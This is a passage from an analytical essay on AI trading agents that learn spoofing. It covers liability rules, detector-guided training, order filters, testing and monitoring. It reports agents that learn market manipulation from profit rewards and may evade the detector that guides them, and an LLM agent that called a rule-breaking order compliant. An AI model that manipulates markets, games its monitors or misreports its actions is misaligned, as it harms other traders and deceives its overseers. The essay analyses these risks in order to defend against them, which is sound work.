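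Deliberate manipulation may also be the larger threat. In WatersTechnology's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, Wellman predicts that people who already manipulate markets will use AI to do it better. An intent rule covers them in principle, but one of them could reward an agent for profit, expecting it to learn spoofing, and then claim to be as ignorant as Anna.

### Strict liability, negligence or a duty to supervise

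Lawmakers could close this gap by making firms liable without proof of intent. Strict liability would hold a firm responsible whenever its agent spoofed. A negligence rule would do so only if the firm had also failed to take reasonable care. A duty to supervise, such as the one in RTS 6, would make the firm liable for inadequate testing or monitoring even if no spoofing occurred.

These rules create different incentives. Suppose proper testing costs $200,000 and cuts an agent's chance of learning to spoof from 10% to 2%. Suppose also that the authorities catch one spoofer in five and inspectors check half of all firms. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out what a firm earns from spoofing.

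| Rule | Expected penalty that testing avoids, for a penalty of $F$ | Penalty above which testing pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent required | 0 | None is high enough |
| Strict liability | (0.10 − 0.02) × 0.2 × F | $12.5 million |
| Negligence | 0.10 × 0.2 × F | $10 million |
| Duty to test, with inspections | 0.5 × F | $400,000 |

The negligence rule needs a smaller penalty than strict liability because a firm that tests properly owes nothing, even if its agent later spoofs.

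The case for strict liability is that the firm chooses the reward, keeps the profits and can best prevent the harm. Opponents can cite the trade groups' objection that honest and manipulative orders often look the same. The earlier calculation about detectors showed that most alerts could be false, and under strict liability an accused firm couldn't clear itself by proving an honest purpose. Market makers might respond by posting fewer orders. Supporters can reply that the authorities would still have to prove that the orders were misleading, since cancelling them would not be an offence in itself. A compromise would make firms return any profit from learned spoofing regardless of fault, but fine only those that knew about it or were careless.

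A negligence rule protects careful firms, and European lawmakers already use similar wording where they penalise people who "ought to have known". The CFTC explicitly excludes negligence from its reading of the spoofing provision, so the United States would probably need new legislation for such a rule. Nobody has settled what a careful firm would do, which is the harder problem. Published warnings make it easier over time, because a firm that trains an agent on profit alone can hardly call spoofing unforeseeable when a regulator has described the risk in print.

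In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl consider regulation across the whole life of a trading system, an approach that suits a duty to supervise. Such a duty needs the smallest penalty in the table because an inspector can find missing tests without catching a spoof. But inspectors can check that a test took place much more easily than they can judge whether it would have revealed spoofing. If a $5,000 test on recorded orders satisfies them, an agent like Anna's could pass it, and firms have no reason to spend $200,000 on a better one.

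## Can a learning trader be kept from manipulating?

A firm can try to keep a trading agent from spoofing by making spoofing unprofitable during training. Byrd did this by building his detector into the training. Nobody else appears to have tried it on an agent that would otherwise learn to spoof just by pursuing profit.

### Two ways to use a detector in training

Write Θ for the detector's score, which lies between 0 and 1. Byrd's first method, reward shaping, reduces the reward for each profitable sale:

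$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta)$$

A sale that makes $1,000 counts as $900 if the score is 0.1 and as $100 if it is 0.9. Losses still count in full. Larger bids make a flat charge per message negligible, but this deduction is a share of the profit, so it grows as the profit does.

The deduction has to be very large to work. Byrd's fixed spoofing rule earned 94 times as much as his fixed honest rule, so honest trading becomes the better choice only if the spoofing score at the moment of sale is above about 0.989. Byrd reports only average scores, and the spoofing rule's average was 0.842. However, the detector made very few errors in testing, so its scores for clear cases may be close enough to 1.

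The second method, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Before each decision, the program adds each possible action to the recent messages and calculates the score that would result, $\Theta_a$. The agent then picks action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)\,(1-\Theta_a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)\,(1-\Theta_b)}}$$

Suppose the agent can bid or wait, and its table lists a value of 4 for bidding and 2 for waiting. Without guidance, it bids 88% of the time. With guidance, if bidding would produce a score of 0.9 and waiting a score of 0, the value of bidding falls to 0.4 and the agent bids 17% of the time.

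When an action's value is negative, the formula can make a suspicious action more likely. If bidding is worth −3 and waiting 0, an unguided agent bids 5% of the time. With the same score of 0.9, the −3 becomes −0.3, and the guided agent bids 43% of the time. Byrd doesn't discuss this case, and his results don't show how often it arose. Multiplying $e^{Q(s,a)}$ by $1-\Theta_a$, instead of multiplying the value inside the exponent, would avoid the problem.

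With reranking, the table also still records that spoofing is profitable, so the agent may need the detector for as long as it trades. Reward shaping changes the values in the table, so its effect could last after the detector is removed. Byrd doesn't report testing either agent with the detector switched off.

### Did the guided agents stop manipulating?

These are Byrd's daily averages:

| Agent | Profit | Detector score | Result for each slower book-reader |
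| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed honest rule | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Restricted agent, which cannot bid or cancel | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted agent | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The guided agents earned about a third as much as the unrestricted agent and avoided its rare, very large losses. The unrestricted agent in this table bid for 2,500 shares at a time; when it bid for 1,500, it earned about twice as much. Byrd concludes that the guided agents traded profitably without learning to spoof.

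The book-readers' losses already cast doubt on that conclusion, as do profits about forty times those of the honest rule. For every group of traders, the gain or loss was in the same direction as with the fixed spoofing rule and about 40% to 80% as large.

The guided agents may simply have spoofed in the old way but less often. The reward-shaped agent's score is 9.5% of the unrestricted agent's, and the reranked agent's is 5.7%. If they spoofed for those fractions of the time and otherwise traded like the restricted agent, their results should have looked like this:

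| | Expected profit | Actual profit | Expected loss per slower book-reader | Actual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward shaping | $6,300 | $19,987 | $74,000 | $86,130 |
| Action reranking | $3,900 | $21,871 | $45,000 | $83,964 |

Occasional spoofing could therefore explain most of the losses alongside the reward-shaped agent, but only about half of those alongside the reranked agent, and much less of either agent's profit. Part of the profit gap may come from the unrestricted agent's disasters, which pull down its average. The calculation is rough because a detector score does not exactly measure how often an agent spoofs.

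The rest could be honest. The book-readers in this market treat any large bid as a sign that the price will rise, so an agent that really wanted to buy 2,500 shares would mislead them too. Or the agents may have found a form of manipulation that the detector misses. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises, and a manipulator can adapt to a detector. *The Agentic Regulator*, which Byrd co-wrote, credits his methods with reducing "the appearance of such behaviors". The evidence supports that if "appearance" means how the orders look to the detector, but it doesn't yet show that the manipulation stopped.

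Two versions of the control missing from Byrd's original experiment would help here too. A researcher could first freeze the guided agents' policies and replace the ten book-readers with traders who ignore the book. If the agents still earned about $20,000 a day, their profit didn't come from misleading anyone. A fall to a few hundred dollars would show that the profit depended on the book-readers' reaction, but not that the agents sought it, because an honest buyer's large bids could also have been raising the price without her planning it. So the researcher should also train new guided agents from scratch in the changed market. If those agents no longer placed large bids, the original agents were probably placing them to make the book-readers react.

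Byrd could run two checks without retraining the agents. He could report how often the guided agents' bids filled, since a genuine buyer's bids should fill fairly often. He could also score the agents' orders with a second detector, trained on a different style of spoofing and never used to guide them. If the first detector's score fell but the second's didn't, the agents had learned only to evade the first detector.

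Byrd recommends that firms guide their agents with several detectors, and that regulators consider requiring them to do so. This would help if the detectors missed different variants of manipulation. Three detectors that each missed half of all new variants would together miss one in eight, provided their errors were independent. If all three were trained on examples from the same programmed spoofer, they would probably miss many of the same variants.

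Detector guidance can also penalize honest agents. A market maker that the detector mistook for a spoofer would lose part of its reward even though it was doing its job. Byrd's experiment can't show how large this penalty would be, because it has no agent that is known to be honest and can use all six actions.

### Removing actions and filtering orders

A simpler safeguard is to remove the actions that spoofing requires, as Byrd did with his restricted agent. But a market maker has to place and cancel limit orders, and an agent that sells only by market order pays the spread every time.

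Preventing traders from cancelling orders wouldn't stop manipulation through real trades. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained had no orders to cancel, but its pattern of trades could still make money.

A firm can also leave the actions available and filter the orders. Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, built a filter for an agent that has a day to sell 100,000 shares on two simulated exchanges. Each minute, the agent chooses how many shares to offer on each exchange and the lowest price it will accept. If it tries to sell more than 10% of a market's volume, the filter reduces the order:

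$$v^* = \min(v,\; 0.1 \times V)$$

Here $v$ is the number of shares the agent wants to sell, $V$ is the market's estimated volume for that minute, and $v^*$ is the number the filter lets through. The filter also raises any price that is too far below the best bid. A third rule prohibits the agent from trading with itself.

This safeguard added little to the cost of selling. The filtered agent's cost was 2.15 hundredths of a percent, compared with 2.05 for an unfiltered agent that broke the limits 1.7 times a day. The difference, about $10 per million dollars of stock, was not statistically significant. Tightening the cap to 5% of volume raised the cost to about 3.5 hundredths of a percent.

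The training also penalised the agent for trying to break the limits, but the agent did not learn to stay within them without the filter. When Borjigin and He switched off the filter partway through a run, the agent soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume. A reranked agent might likewise return to spoofing if its detector failed.

None of this tests spoofing. The agent can only sell, so it can't place a misleading bid, and the rule against trading with itself never applies. The filter works because each limit is a clear condition on a single order. Spoofing is a pattern across several orders, each acceptable on its own, and nobody has written a rule that blocks it without also restricting honest market makers.

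A size limit may not stop a pump-and-dump either. In the earlier price-impact example, the trader made $10 under the square-root rule by buying 100 shares four times and selling all 400 at once. If a filter limited every order to 100 shares, she would have to sell in four lots, at an average of $10.045 instead of $10.060, but she would still make $4.

Borjigin and He also propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which a firm could show a regulator that every order obeyed the rules without revealing the orders. They only simulated this step. Such a proof could reduce how much the regulator has to trust the firm, but it would certify only compliance with written rules, so a spoofer who stayed within the limits on volume and price could still produce a valid proof.

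Filters also matter for agents built on language models, which can read the rules but don't reliably follow them. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave such agents $100,000 to trade under rules spelled out in the prompt. For the three models with enough completed sessions, 8% to 12% of submitted orders broke a market rule on average. In a run with an older model, the agent wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, past the 10% daily limit, then tried to sell at that price and described the order as compliant. The simulator blocked all orders that broke the rules. It has no order book, and trades don't move the price, so the experiment shows how often these agents break explicit rules but not whether they would manipulate a market.

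### Choosing a safer reward

Cartea and colleagues found less spoofing at higher levels of inventory aversion, λ, so a designer could try raising λ until the agent's best policy includes no spoofing.

The Cisco figures suggest that a λ high enough to prevent spoofing in one situation would also stop much honest market making. In the earlier two-step example, spoofing stopped being the best plan when λ reached about 0.1 cents. Now take an honest market maker in a book that stays neutral. She buys one unit at the bid and sells it later at the ask, for a total gain of one cent. Her offer has a 10.05% chance of filling at each step, so she holds the unit for about ten steps and incurs a penalty of about 10λ. Her round trip is therefore worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.1 cents.

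A penalty aimed at spoofing itself would interfere less with honest trading. A firm could charge its agent an internal fine, like the expected fine in the model in Cartea (2020). But the firm would need a detector to decide when to charge it, and any spoofing the detector missed would go unpenalized.

Tsaknaki and colleagues call for careful reward design, but in a market like theirs, correct accounting wouldn't be enough because the manipulative round trip is profitable. The designer would have to exclude from the reward the profit from the agent's own effect on the price. Without that effect, every round trip in their market loses money on average, so the agent would learn not to make one. The reward should still include the costs of the agent's price impact, or the agent would trade too aggressively. Outside a simulator, the firm would have to estimate that impact, which was difficult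 with Tsaknaki and colleagues' fitted models.

### Checks before deployment

Cartea and colleagues present their conditions on fill probabilities as a simple test of whether an algorithm will learn to spoof. The test needs only order-book data, so a firm can run it before training an agent. But all six Nasdaq shares met the two main inequalities, so a firm that refused to deploy an agent where those inequalities held couldn't have used one to trade any of the six.

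The calculation becomes more useful if the firm adds its own reward. With an estimate of λ, the firm can compute the best policy in the model and check whether it places large orders and then trades on the other side. This would show whether the reward encourages spoofing in that market, but not whether it encourages pump-and-dump. The check covers only orders at the best prices, and it works only if real traders respond to a large order roughly as the model assumes.

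The firm also needs to test the trained agent in a simulator whose traders react to its orders. Such a test can miss rare behaviour. An agent with a 1% chance of spoofing on any given day would have a 37% chance of getting through a hundred test days without spoofing.

A firm could undo much of the benefit of careful training by deploying whichever agent earns the most. Suppose each training run has a 10% chance of producing a spoofer and the firm trains twenty agents. There is an 88% chance that at least one of them spoofs. If spoofing is the most profitable strategy, the firm will usually deploy a spoofer. It could avoid this by checking for manipulation before ranking the agents by profit, but it would have to examine all twenty.

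### Monitoring live orders

Monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss, including an agent that changes after deployment. *The Agentic Regulator* proposes monitors at three levels: beside each agent, across the firm, and outside it. The firm-level monitor would combine the orders of all the firm's agents, because separate monitors could miss manipulation split between two agents, such as when one places a large bid and the other sells to the buyers it attracts. The outside monitor would look for similar patterns across several firms. The proposal is sensible, but the paper does not test it experimentally.

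An exchange sees every firm's orders on its own market but has no access to the firms' policies or training records. A firm can inspect its own policies and training records, but it has a financial reason to leave a profitable agent alone. Neither can easily see manipulation that involves another firm on another exchange.

False alarms are the main ongoing problem with monitoring orders. The method in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* can flag suspicious orders as they arrive, without knowing who sent them. In a test on Coinbase, it flagged about 1.5 million orders a day, far too many for people to investigate. A firm could narrow the search by checking only its own large orders that came shortly before or after a trade on the other side.

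Language models don't yet look like a good replacement for specialised detectors. Luo and colleagues asked several models to judge 900 marked records, some of which belonged to patterns such as spoofing and wash trading. A detector trained on labelled examples did better with the same visible evidence. Some account names hinted at the trader's role, and when the researchers replaced them with neutral names, the models' F1 scores fell by 8 to 18 points. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms. The records came from templates, so real manipulation could be harder to recognise.

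In a separate test, models judged whether orders obeyed the trading rules. One of them, Claude Fable, was more likely to approve a rule-breaking order after reading the trader's explanation. An explicit instruction to check the order against the rules reduced this error. A monitor should probably judge the orders before it sees any explanation.

Monitoring also acts only after the orders have reached the market. Under the British deadline for alerts, an agent could spoof for a whole trading day before anyone at the firm received one.
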